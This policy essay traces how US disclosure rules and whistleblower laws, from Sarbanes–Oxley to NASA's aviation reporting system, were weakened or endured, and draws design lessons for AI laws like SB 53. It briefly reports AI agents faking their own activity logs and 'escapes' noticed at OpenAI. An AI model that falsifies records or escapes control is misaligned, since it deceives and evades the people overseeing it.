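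After the repeal, the 2010 statute still required the SEC to write a rule, as Weil's *President Trump Approves Repeal of SEC Resource Extraction Payment Disclosure Rule* notes, but the Congressional Review Act barred it from writing substantially the same one. In December 2020 the commissioners adopted a third version in a 3–2 vote (Mayer Brown's *Third Time’s the Charm?* (2020)). It exempts smaller companies, lets the others combine payments of the same type, and reduces their liability for mistakes, according to LawCast's *SEC Rules Requiring Disclosures for Resource Extraction Companies* (2021). The SEC also gave companies two years to prepare.

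Oxfam could force the SEC to act because Congress had set a deadline in the statute, but it had no such remedy when Congress itself changed its position.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

The Toxics Release Inventory ran for two decades before the government seriously weakened it, and the damage lasted little more than two years. Congress created the inventory in 1986, after the Bhopal disaster. In December 2006, the EPA relaxed the reporting rules at the urging of part of the small-business lobby, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA Reverses Bush-Era Toxics Release Inventory Blackout* (2009).

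EPA's *TRI Burden Reduction Rule* let more factories use a short form that names a chemical without giving amounts. Previously, a factory could use the form only if its waste containing the chemical came to no more than 500 pounds a year. The rule raised the limit to 5,000 pounds for most chemicals, provided that the factory released no more than 2,000 pounds of that into the environment. So a factory that released 1,900 pounds of a solvent every year could stop publishing the figure. For the most persistent poisons, such as mercury, only factories that released none could use the short form.

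Thirteen states sued to reverse the change. SEJ's *Groups call on EPA to settle suit, restore TRI* reports that 238 organisations and nearly 1,300 individuals asked the EPA on 1 March 2009 to settle the case. Ten days later President Obama signed a spending law with a clause by Senator Frank Lautenberg that defunded the 2006 rule and nullified it. The EPA restored the old thresholds in April. In 2019 Congress added PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, to the inventory.

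Olson's theory would not have predicted this rescue, but state governments and campaign groups used the data and had their own lawyers. They were also lucky that a new president had taken office in January and that Congress had to pass a spending law anyway. If the 2008 election had gone the other way, the looser rule might have lasted for years.

### Company accounts

Financial reporting rules have lasted longer than any of the other disclosure rules here. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress required companies that sell shares to the public to publish their accounts, and in 1934 it created the SEC to enforce this. Companies have also had to report every quarter since 1970, and since the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 their executives have had to certify the accounts. That act also required outside auditors to check companies' internal controls, although Congress later excused smaller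 companies from this check in 2010 and many newly listed ones in 2012.

Quarterly reporting is now in doubt. According to Persson's *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back* (2026), the SEC proposed in 2026 to let companies report twice a year instead, a schedule it had tried and abandoned decades earlier. Keep It Quarterly, which opposes the change, claims in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) that the public sent more than 200,000 comments, 99% of them opposed.

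A campaign that asks its supporters to write in can produce a figure like that, so it may be weak evidence of what the typical investor thinks. However, a survey also found that investors mostly prefer quarterly reports (Cohn, 2026, *Investors oppose semiannual reporting, says poll*). Professional bodies for financial advisers and analysts warned that the change would widen information gaps and raise costs (Almazora, 2026, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*).

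Despite this, the SEC had not withdrawn the proposal by late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) argued that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms. The SEC has also proposed reducing what companies must disclose about executive pay (Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*).

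Still, the rules on company accounts have fared much better than the two Dodd–Frank rules, even though the SEC oversees all three. One likely reason is that investors, many of whom are rich and well organised, use accounts to protect their own money. The rules on minerals and payments were mainly meant to help people who owned no shares, such as Congolese villagers and the citizens of oil-producing countries. SB 53 is more like those two rules, because most of the people an AI catastrophe would hurt will never read a company's risk report.

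### Federal employees and the meaning of "any"

Congress first protected federal whistleblowers in 1978, but a 1984 government study found that the law had not increased the number of whistleblowers. The study also found that a growing share of employees who saw wrongdoing had kept quiet because they feared reprisals (cited in Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012*, 2012).

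In 1989 Congress therefore unanimously passed the Whistleblower Protection Act. It covers "any disclosure" that an employee reasonably believes is evidence of lawbreaking, gross waste, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Nearly all appeals went to a single court, the Federal Circuit, which steadily added exceptions:

- In 1995 it excluded reports made to the person responsible for the wrongdoing.
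- In 1998 it excluded reports that employees made as part of their normal duties.
- In 2000 it excluded information that was already known.

In 1994 a House committee complained that the board that first hears these cases did not understand that "any" in the law means "any". Congress amended the law, but the court kept narrowing it. The 1998 exception would be especially damaging at an AI company, because reporting dangers is a safety tester's normal job.

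No industry seems to have lobbied for these rulings. The Senate committee thought the judges were worried that employees would claim to be whistleblowers in ordinary disputes with their managers. That worry is reasonable, but the judges responded by excluding whole classes of reports, when they could have asked in each case whether the report had caused the punishment.

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Federal Employee Protection of Disclosures Act* (2005) lists five bills that senators introduced between 2000 and 2004 to repair the law. Congress passed a repair bill in November 2012, seventeen years after the first of the three rulings. It overturned all three, but it added a requirement that employees who report dangers as part of their job prove that the agency meant to retaliate.

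The Trump administration has since found a way to reduce the law's reach without amending it. In June 2026 the president moved about 8,000 senior civil servants into a category of employees whom the government can dismiss for any reason (Hsu, 2026, *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers*). The 1989 act excludes certain policy-making posts, so these employees may have lost its protection too. A pending lawsuit challenges the rule that created the category. In July the administration also moved several kinds of employee appeal from an independent board to the Office of Personnel Management, which reports to the president (Wagner, 2026, *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*).

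Some federal whistleblowers can still pursue their cases. An employee of the Department of Veterans Affairs had data showing that a flawed AI tool was harming veterans' claims. The department approved his blog post and then let him go. Santiago (2026) reports in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* that the department failed in September to block his case.

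### Sarbanes–Oxley after Enron

The whistleblower clause of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, protects employees of listed companies who report fraud. Campaigners thought it was the best whistleblower law in the world. It split the burden of proof as California's law does, and it let the Labor Department order a company to reinstate a whistleblower.

Very few whistleblowers won. For *Unfulfilled Expectations*, the law professor Richard Moberly collected every decision, including unpublished ones, on complaints filed in the first three years. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which investigates the complaints, decided 361 cases and found for the employee in 13 (3.6%). Judges within the Labor Department decided 93 appeals and found for the employee in six (6.5%). In fiscal 2006, OSHA resolved another 159 complaints and upheld none.

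Most employees lost before anyone considered why their employer had punished them. OSHA rejected two-thirds of cases on legal grounds, and the judges rejected 95%. Some employees had missed the 90-day deadline, some worked for a private subsidiary or contractor of a listed company, and some had reported general fraud rather than securities fraud.

Even when OSHA considered the employer's reasons, it found for the employee in only 10.7% of cases, compared with 55.6% for the judges. Moberly concluded that OSHA was applying the burden of proof wrongly. The judges' figure comes from only about ten cases, since they upheld six complaints in total. His conclusion is still plausible, because Congress had deliberately made this part of the test easy for employees.

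The figures may make the law look worse than it was. If settlements count as successes, the success rate at the OSHA stage rises from 2.6% of all complaints filed to 14.2%. Michael Delikat, a lawyer who heads an employment practice, said in Treasury & Risk's *Some employees might feel a little grumpy or dopey* (2007) that companies resolved many more claims before employees filed them, and that some complainants were just disgruntled. Moberly acknowledges that nobody can tell how many complaints deserved to win. But airline employees, whose law was the model for this one, won 9.8% of their cases at OSHA, more than twice the rate under this law.

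There are two explanations for OSHA's record. Mother Jones' *OSHA* (2007) claims that big business groups got Congress to put a notoriously weak agency in charge. Moberly thinks that officials read an ambiguous new law narrowly and that OSHA was short of money. Both could be true, but only the first would be regulatory capture, and it needs evidence about how Congress chose the agency.

The poor record continued, and by May 2011 OSHA had upheld 21 complaints and dismissed 1,211, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2011). Congress had begun to strengthen the law in 2010, when it doubled the filing deadline to 180 days, as Moberly had recommended, covered subsidiaries and banned forced arbitration. The Supreme Court extended the law to contractors' employees in 2014. In 2024, in *Murray v. UBS Securities*, it confirmed that employees don't have to prove their employer intended to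 retaliate.

The employee in that case, Trevor Murray, lost his job at the bank UBS in 2012, and a jury awarded him about $900,000 in 2017. An appeals court threw out the verdict, the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2024, and in February 2025 the appeals court threw out the verdict again because of a different flaw in the jury instructions. His case had changed the law for other whistleblowers, but he still had no final judgment thirteen years after losing his job.

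### Telling the boss first

Dodd–Frank gave financial whistleblowers a second way to sue for retaliation, with double back pay and a longer deadline. The property company Digital Realty fired Paul Somers, a vice-president, after he told senior managers, but not the SEC, about suspected breaches of securities law. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that he could not sue under Dodd–Frank, because the law defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC.

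The Court's reading fits the text, but the result is perverse. Most employees tell a manager first, and they can be fired before they qualify for Dodd–Frank's protection. Their lawyers should now advise them to contact the government immediately, which employers don't want either. Employees can still bring claims under Sarbanes–Oxley, but the deadline is much shorter and they can't get double back pay.

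In 2019 the House of Representatives voted 410 to 12 to cover internal reports, but the Senate never voted on the bill. The wording that excludes those reports is therefore still law more than eight years after the ruling.

### Hidden cameras on farms

State legislators have also made it a crime to gather the evidence a whistleblower would need. Animal-welfare groups send investigators to take jobs on farms and secretly film how workers treat the animals. In 2008, one such video from a California slaughterhouse led to what was then the largest meat recall in US history. About ten states have passed laws against these investigations, most of them since 2012. Critics call them "ag-gag" laws.

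Idaho passed its law in 2014, after an investigator filmed workers beating cows at a large dairy. The state dairy industry's association drafted the bill, which banned people from lying to get into a farm and from filming there without the owner's consent, with a penalty of up to a year in jail. Missouri's 2012 law requires farm employees who film suspected cruelty to give the recording to the police within 24 hours. This stops an investigator from staying long enough to find out whether the cruelty is routine, although it sounds like a protection for animals.

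The First Amendment has helped the investigators' supporters win some court cases, as it helped the manufacturers. In 2018, a federal appeals court struck down Idaho's ban on filming but let the state punish people who lie to get a farm job if they intend to harm the business. Other courts have struck down all or part of the laws in Utah, Kansas and North Carolina. A judge struck down Iowa's first law in 2019, but legislators passed a new one two months later and added others after that. An appeals court upheld two of the replacements in 2024.

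Undercover investigators take a job to expose the employer, unlike an AI engineer who discovers a danger in the course of her work. But a state could also punish the engineer under a law against copying files or recording meetings, without changing the statute that protects her report.

### Boeing

In 2018, Ed Pierson, a manager at the factory that built Boeing's 737 MAX, warned executives that exhausted staff were making mistakes and urged them to pause production. Two of the planes crashed within the next year, killing 346 people. Investigators mainly blamed flight-control software rather than the factory, so a pause might not have prevented the crashes. But in late 2020 Congress explicitly added aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers to the aviation whistleblower law it had passed in 2000.

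The law has been slow to help the people it covers. John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's factory in South Carolina, said his managers had pressured him to ignore defects and punished him for refusing. Federal inspectors upheld some of his concerns in 2017. He filed a retaliation complaint in January of that year, and OSHA took about four years to reject it. He appealed, but died in March 2024, before he had finished giving evidence and three months before the hearing. The coroner ruled his death a suicide. Boeing denied retaliating against him.

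Another Boeing engineer, Sam Salehpour, told a Senate committee the next month that managers had threatened him for questioning how the company joined sections of its 787. Boeing disputed his engineering claims and said it prohibits retaliation. Congress had strengthened the statute by then, but strengthening a statute does not reduce the backlog at the agency that enforces it.

### The nine cases compared

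| Safeguard | What prompted it | How it lost force | Main defenders | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts (1934) | Crash of 1929 | Exemptions for small and new companies | Investors and analysts | Stronger than in 1934, with cuts proposed |
| Toxics Release Inventory (1986) | Bhopal disaster | EPA raised thresholds in 2006 | States, campaign groups, Senator Lautenberg | Restored in 2009, later extended |
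| Payments to governments (2010) | Campaign against corruption | Court ruling, delay, repeal by Congress | Oxfam and other campaign groups | Weaker replacement in force |
| Conflict minerals (2010) | Campaign over the war in Congo | Free-speech ruling, then reduced enforcement | Human-rights groups | Partly in force |
| Whistleblower Protection Act (1989) | Failure of the 1978 law | Court rulings, then reclassification of staff | Senators, whistleblower groups | Repaired in 2012, may cover fewer people since 2026 |
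| Sarbanes–Oxley whistleblower clause (2002) | Enron | Narrow rulings and weak enforcement | Congress, the Supreme Court | Strengthened in 2010 |
| Dodd–Frank retaliation clause (2010) | Financial crisis of 2008 | Supreme Court ruling in 2018 | House of Representatives | Still narrowed |
| Freedom to investigate farms | No single event | New state crimes | Animal-welfare and press groups | Partly restored by courts |
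| Aviation whistleblower law (2000) | Concern about air safety | Slow enforcement | Congress, after the 737 MAX crashes | Extended in 2020, still slow |

All nine safeguards lost some force at some point. Congress repealed only one, the payments rule, and the SEC later replaced it. Four are stronger on paper than when they began: company accounts, the Toxics Release Inventory, the Sarbanes–Oxley clause and the aviation law. Another four are weaker: the payments rule, the conflict-minerals rule, the Dodd–Frank clause and the freedom to investigate farms. The Whistleblower Protection Act is hard to classify because the 2012 amendments strengthened its protections, but the 2026 order may have reduced the number of people it covers.

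Repairs were often slow. The Toxics Release Inventory recovered in a little over two years, but Sarbanes–Oxley whistleblowers waited eight years for Congress to fix the worst gaps, and federal employees waited seventeen. Eight years is longer than ChatGPT has been available, so a repair that slow could come too late for AI.

### Alarm and organised interests

Public alarm mostly helped these safeguards. Disasters or scandals led Congress to create four of them and to extend the aviation law. None of those reactions was clearly a moral panic, because the events behind them, including Bhopal and Enron, did enormous damage.

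Fear or hostility contributed to the weakening in only two cases. When Congress hurriedly created the Transportation Security Administration after the September 2001 attacks, it let the agency set its own employment rules, and the Whistleblower Protection Act didn't cover airport screeners until 2012. In Idaho, some legislators compared undercover investigators to terrorists, which is close to what Cohen meant by folk devils. But the dairy industry also had an obvious commercial reason to want the law, and there is little sign that the public shared the legislators' hostility.

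Organised interests explain most of the damage to the disclosure rules, and no panic was involved. Business groups sued over the payments and conflict-minerals rules soon after the SEC adopted them, and small businesses pressed for weaker reporting of toxic emissions and lighter audits. These groups did not always wait for public attention to fade, since the first lawsuits came only two years after Dodd–Frank.

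The four whistleblower statutes lost force mostly because judges read them narrowly and an agency enforced them badly. Employers benefited and sometimes argued for the narrow readings in court, but nobody needed to run a lobbying campaign. The sceptics' theory about concentrated interests therefore explains what happened to disclosure rules better than what happened to whistleblower laws.

These nine cases offer little support for the warning that safeguards could be turned to harmful new uses. Missouri's law on farm videos comes closest, because its duty to report cruelty serves to obstruct investigations, but legislators seem to have designed it that way from the start. In the other eight cases, opponents weakened or narrowed the safeguard but did not turn it to a harmful new use.

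Nine cases cannot show how often safeguards weaken. These were chosen partly because they are well known and resemble AI laws, and they are well known partly because people fought over them. Three of the nine come from Dodd–Frank, so they shared many of the same opponents. Even in a random sample of nine, finding that four had weakened would be consistent with a true share of about 14% to 79%.

Choosing famous cases probably makes safeguards look more fragile than they are, because it leaves out rules that work without attracting attention. But it also leaves out rules that failed so early that few people remember them. For example, the SEC adopted a rule in 2024 requiring companies to disclose climate risks. According to 3BL Media's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Climate Disclosure Rules*, the agency proposed rescinding it in June 2026, before it had taken effect.

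## Design features that help safeguards last

Company accounts have survived partly because rich, well-organised investors use them. Legislators can't guarantee an AI law users like that, but they can make the law depend less on one official, one budget or one year of public interest. Eight design features might help, though nobody has tested them on a large sample of laws, so the evidence for each is usually one or two cases.

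### Letting people sue

If only one official can enforce a law, enforcement stops when that official loses interest. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek penalties from a company that breaks the disclosure rules. A private right to sue would let other people enforce the rules too.

The law behind the Toxics Release Inventory lets citizens sue companies that fail to file required forms. In 1995 an environmental group told a Chicago steel company that it planned to sue over forms the company had failed to file since 1988, and the company promptly filed them all. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), the Supreme Court threw out the group's lawsuit because the forms were no longer missing, but the threat alone had already produced years of overdue reports.

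S. 1792 would let whistleblowers take a stalled complaint to court. They need this right because an agency may reject their complaints. According to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley protested in 2010 that the Labor Department had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases because it read the Sarbanes–Oxley Act narrowly.

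The drawback of a private right to sue is more lawsuits, including some from competitors. If anyone could sue over a badly worded risk assessment, companies would probably publish as little as possible. Legislators could allow lawsuits only over missing documents and unreported incidents, and let the winner recover legal fees but no damages.

### Paying whistleblowers

Rewards encourage people to report and create a group that will defend the law. Under the False Claims Act, private citizens who sue companies for defrauding the federal government can keep a share of what the government recovers. Congress cut the rewards sharply in 1943, and few people used the law for the next four decades. After Congress restored the rewards in 1986, many lawyers began to specialise in these cases, and Congress has since strengthened the act again. The 1943 cut shows that rewards alone don't protect a law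 from being weakened.

Whistleblower lawyers and groups now campaign on AI as well. Twenty-two organisations signed a letter supporting S. 1792, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. One was the National Whistleblower Center, co-founded by Stephen Kohn, the lawyer behind the SEC complaint against OpenAI.

The bill itself offers no rewards, and it has no fines from which to pay them. Gitau and colleagues propose fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for retaliation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $50 million. Suppose Congress also gave the whistleblower 10% of the fine. An employee with a 60% chance of facing retaliation and a 50% chance of then winning would have an expected reward of:

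0.60 × 0.50 × $5 million = $1.5 million

In the earlier example, an employee with those odds expected to lose $600,000 in equity, so even half the maximum fine would more than cover it.

Rewards can also attract huge numbers of tips, like those the SEC gets from its two most prolific tipsters, so an AI office would need enough staff to find the useful ones.

### A standard form and people who need it

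SB 53 makes companies publish a report with every new model, so no official has to decide each year whether to ask for one. But each company chooses its own format. The Midas Project had to compare several long documents to discover that OpenAI had not published the risk tiers it promised. If California had required a form with one box for each risk, anyone could have spotted the empty boxes on the day of release.

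A standard form also lets people see what information is lost when reporting rules are weakened. When the EPA raised the thresholds for reporting toxic releases in 2006, campaigners could show which figures would disappear. But companies work towards whatever the form measures. Pounds of chemicals released were a crude measure of danger, and a list of AI tests could be out of date within a year. It would be safer to standardise the questions, such as which tests the company ran, who ran them and what it left out, and let the tests change.

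A disclosure report does little good unless somebody relies on it. Legislators could require state agencies to read an AI model's report before buying the model. Insurers and companies that build products on other companies' models might also come to depend on the reports. These users would push for the information they need, but their needs may differ from the public's. An insurer, for example, cares about claims it might have to pay, and its policies may exclude catastrophes.

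### Several governments and a protected budget

A rule is harder to eliminate if several governments have it. When Congress cancelled the rule on oil and mining payments in 2017, the European Union and Canada kept theirs, so many companies still had to publish their payments. A federal minimum for AI labs would add a national rule while leaving the states' own rules in place.

The drawback is that companies have to follow several sets of rules. States can reduce this burden by copying one another, but they then copy mistakes too, as New York and Illinois did with California's definition of an incident. A federal floor also requires Congress to act. Committees cleared 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the full House by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

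A government can also weaken a law by cutting the budget of the office that enforces it. The SEC avoids part of this problem because it pays whistleblowers from a fund that it refills with penalties, so Congress doesn't have to approve the awards each year. New York's AI office, which large developers will fund, is safer from budget cuts, but it may hesitate to upset the few companies that pay for it.

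Separate funding does not protect an agency from its own leaders. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director declined to ask for more money, and that July Congress lowered the maximum the bureau could request. Separate funding also gives elected legislators less control over an agency that does its job badly.

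### Outside checks

An outside reviewer can notice when a company stops following its own rules, even if officials and journalists have lost interest. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. Employees may also tell a reviewer about problems they had kept from senior managers.

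The reviews vary a great deal. In the weakest version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm reads documents such as policies and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the most thorough version, accountants and technical experts examine the company's code and monitoring systems every year, and the company delays some of its plans if it has broken its framework in important areas. A law that requires only "an audit" could result in the weakest version.

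Outside reviewers can also leak secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents that third parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce this risk by showing sensitive documents only in a secure room and recording which files a reviewer opens. A careless audit may be worse than none because it gives people false reassurance.

Reviewers also need evidence to examine. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state AI laws require companies to report incidents but don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the companies must keep. This gap matters more for AI than for most industries because AI systems can falsify the evidence themselves, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they faked some of their own activity logs.

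### Reviewing definitions on a schedule

Definitions in technology laws go out of date quickly. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, according to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The paper argues that a regulator should define which models a law covers, because it can update the definition faster than a legislature can.

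SB 53 takes a weaker approach. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Legislators can ignore the advice, and the duty doesn't cover the definition that has caused the most trouble so far, that of a critical safety incident.

Every review also gives lobbyists another chance to narrow the law. The existing definition should therefore stay in force unless legislators or officials change it. If the law expired whenever they failed to agree, its opponents could end it just by blocking a vote.

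### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control instruction while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

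The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. It soon realised that pilots would not admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so it asked NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976, and the FAA helps pay for it.

Anyone can report a hazard or a mistake to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Two NASA analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the sender for details, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA then returns the part of the form with the sender's name as a receipt and keeps no copy. It removes other identifying details and destroys the original report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that NASA has never breached this confidentiality.

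Suppose a pilot misreads an altitude, flies too low and reports it to NASA. The FAA can't use her report against her. It might still learn of the mistake from an air traffic controller and find that she broke the rules. Even then, it will not fine her or suspend her licence if:

- she broke the rule by accident
- no crime or accident was involved, and the mistake does not suggest that she is unqualified or incompetent
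- the FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years
- she sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have noticed it

NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to accident investigators and the FAA, without removing the names. Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA in the late 1970s, thought the original immunity protected too much, and the agency narrowed it in 1979.

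Pilots kept reporting anyway. The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now usually receives more than 10,000, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports in total and sent over 8,150 safety alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. After one alert in 2023, a representative of Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge a painted "X" that pilots might miss in bad weather and move it closer to the runway. The reports also contributed to a 1981 rule that bans unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight.

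These figures measure activity, and NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. NASA doesn't verify the reports, and it can't order anyone to fix a hazard. But the system has lasted 50 years, even though it depends on FAA funding. One reason may be that pilots benefit from it directly. In *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the pilots' association AOPA urged its members to answer NASA's request for comments on the system.

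### Confidentiality during a panic

Confidential reporting may help people stay candid when the public is alarmed, because it reveals what went wrong without revealing who did it. A journalist can search NASA's public database of aviation safety reports and find that crews keep misreading the same sign, but can't use it to identify a pilot to blame. OpenAI had no such protection when California's attorney general quoted its published admissions in his lawsuit.

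A confidential reporting system for AI could collect near misses, such as the escapes OpenAI noticed in May 2026, and warn other companies about them. The exception for accidents also makes sense for AI, because a company that has hurt somebody should not be able to hide the harm by reporting it confidentially.

Anonymity would be harder to maintain, however, because there are so few frontier developers that a detailed account of an escape could identify the one responsible. The body might have to combine several cases or wait months before publishing. The FAA waives only its own penalties, so under a similar system AI employees would still need a law that stops their employers from retaliating.

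### Which information should stay confidential

The main objection to a confidential channel is that the industry could capture it without anyone noticing. If an office receives alarming reports and does nothing, outsiders can't complain because they never saw the reports. Documented cases of this happening to a safety reporting system are hard to find, but successful capture of a secret channel would also be hard to document.

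Aviation has some protection against this. NASA collects the reports but doesn't regulate airlines, and it publishes anonymised reports that anyone can compare with what the FAA does. The nuclear industry's peer reviews were secret, but government inspectors provided a second check. California's quarterly summaries on internal models have no public versions and no inspectors to provide such a check.

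Winter and Bullock suggest publishing what companies can reveal without harming themselves or the public, and sending more sensitive details to a government office that can store them securely. Applied to the information discussed here, that might mean:

| Information | Best channel |
|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, summaries of test results, auditors' conclusions | Public |
| Incidents that harmed outsiders | Public, without details that would help an attacker |
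| Near misses and employees' warnings | Confidential, with anonymised reports later |
| Ways around safeguards, weak points in security | Confidential |
| Number of confidential reports and what officials did about them | Public |

The last row is the cheapest protection against capture, since an office can publish those numbers without revealing any company's secrets.

Winter and Bullock would have the federal government receive the confidential reports because most states lack the staff and security to handle them. The burden on companies would be small. Winter and Bullock estimate that under a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have sent one email every few months. But that rule was abandoned after President Trump revoked the order behind it, so states would take a risk by giving up their own reporting channels before Congress enacts a federal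 one.

### SB 53 and S. 1792 compared

Sayidali and colleagues call S. 1792 the strongest federal proposal for protecting AI whistleblowers. The table shows which of the eight features S. 1792 and SB 53 each have.

| Feature | SB 53 | S. 1792 (not law) |
|---|---|---|
| Private right to sue | Partial: whistleblowers only | Present: whistleblowers can go to court after 180 days |
| Rewards | Absent | Absent |
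| Automatic publication in a standard form | Partial: automatic, but no standard form | Absent |
| Organised users | Partial: a few nonprofits and researchers | Partial: 22 groups support it |
| Several jurisdictions with a federal floor | Partial: similar laws elsewhere, no federal floor | Partial: national, but doesn't cover reports that a company broke state law |
| Protected funding | Absent | Absent |
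| Outside verification | Absent | Absent |
| Scheduled review of definitions | Partial: covers models and developers, not incidents | Absent |

Some of the gaps in S. 1792 matter less than they seem. A whistleblower law has no reports to publish, and the bill's "substantial and specific danger" standard will not go out of date the way a spending threshold does. The bill's omission of state law violations is more serious, because SB 53 and the laws modeled on it contain most of the American rules that an AI company might break. Gitau and colleagues recommend extending the bill to breaches of state AI laws.

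A new California bill, the Assure Act, may soon fill the largest gap in SB 53. It would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Legislators could also add a standard form and a yearly review of what counts as an incident to the bill. Neither addition would let officials or competitors delay a model's release.
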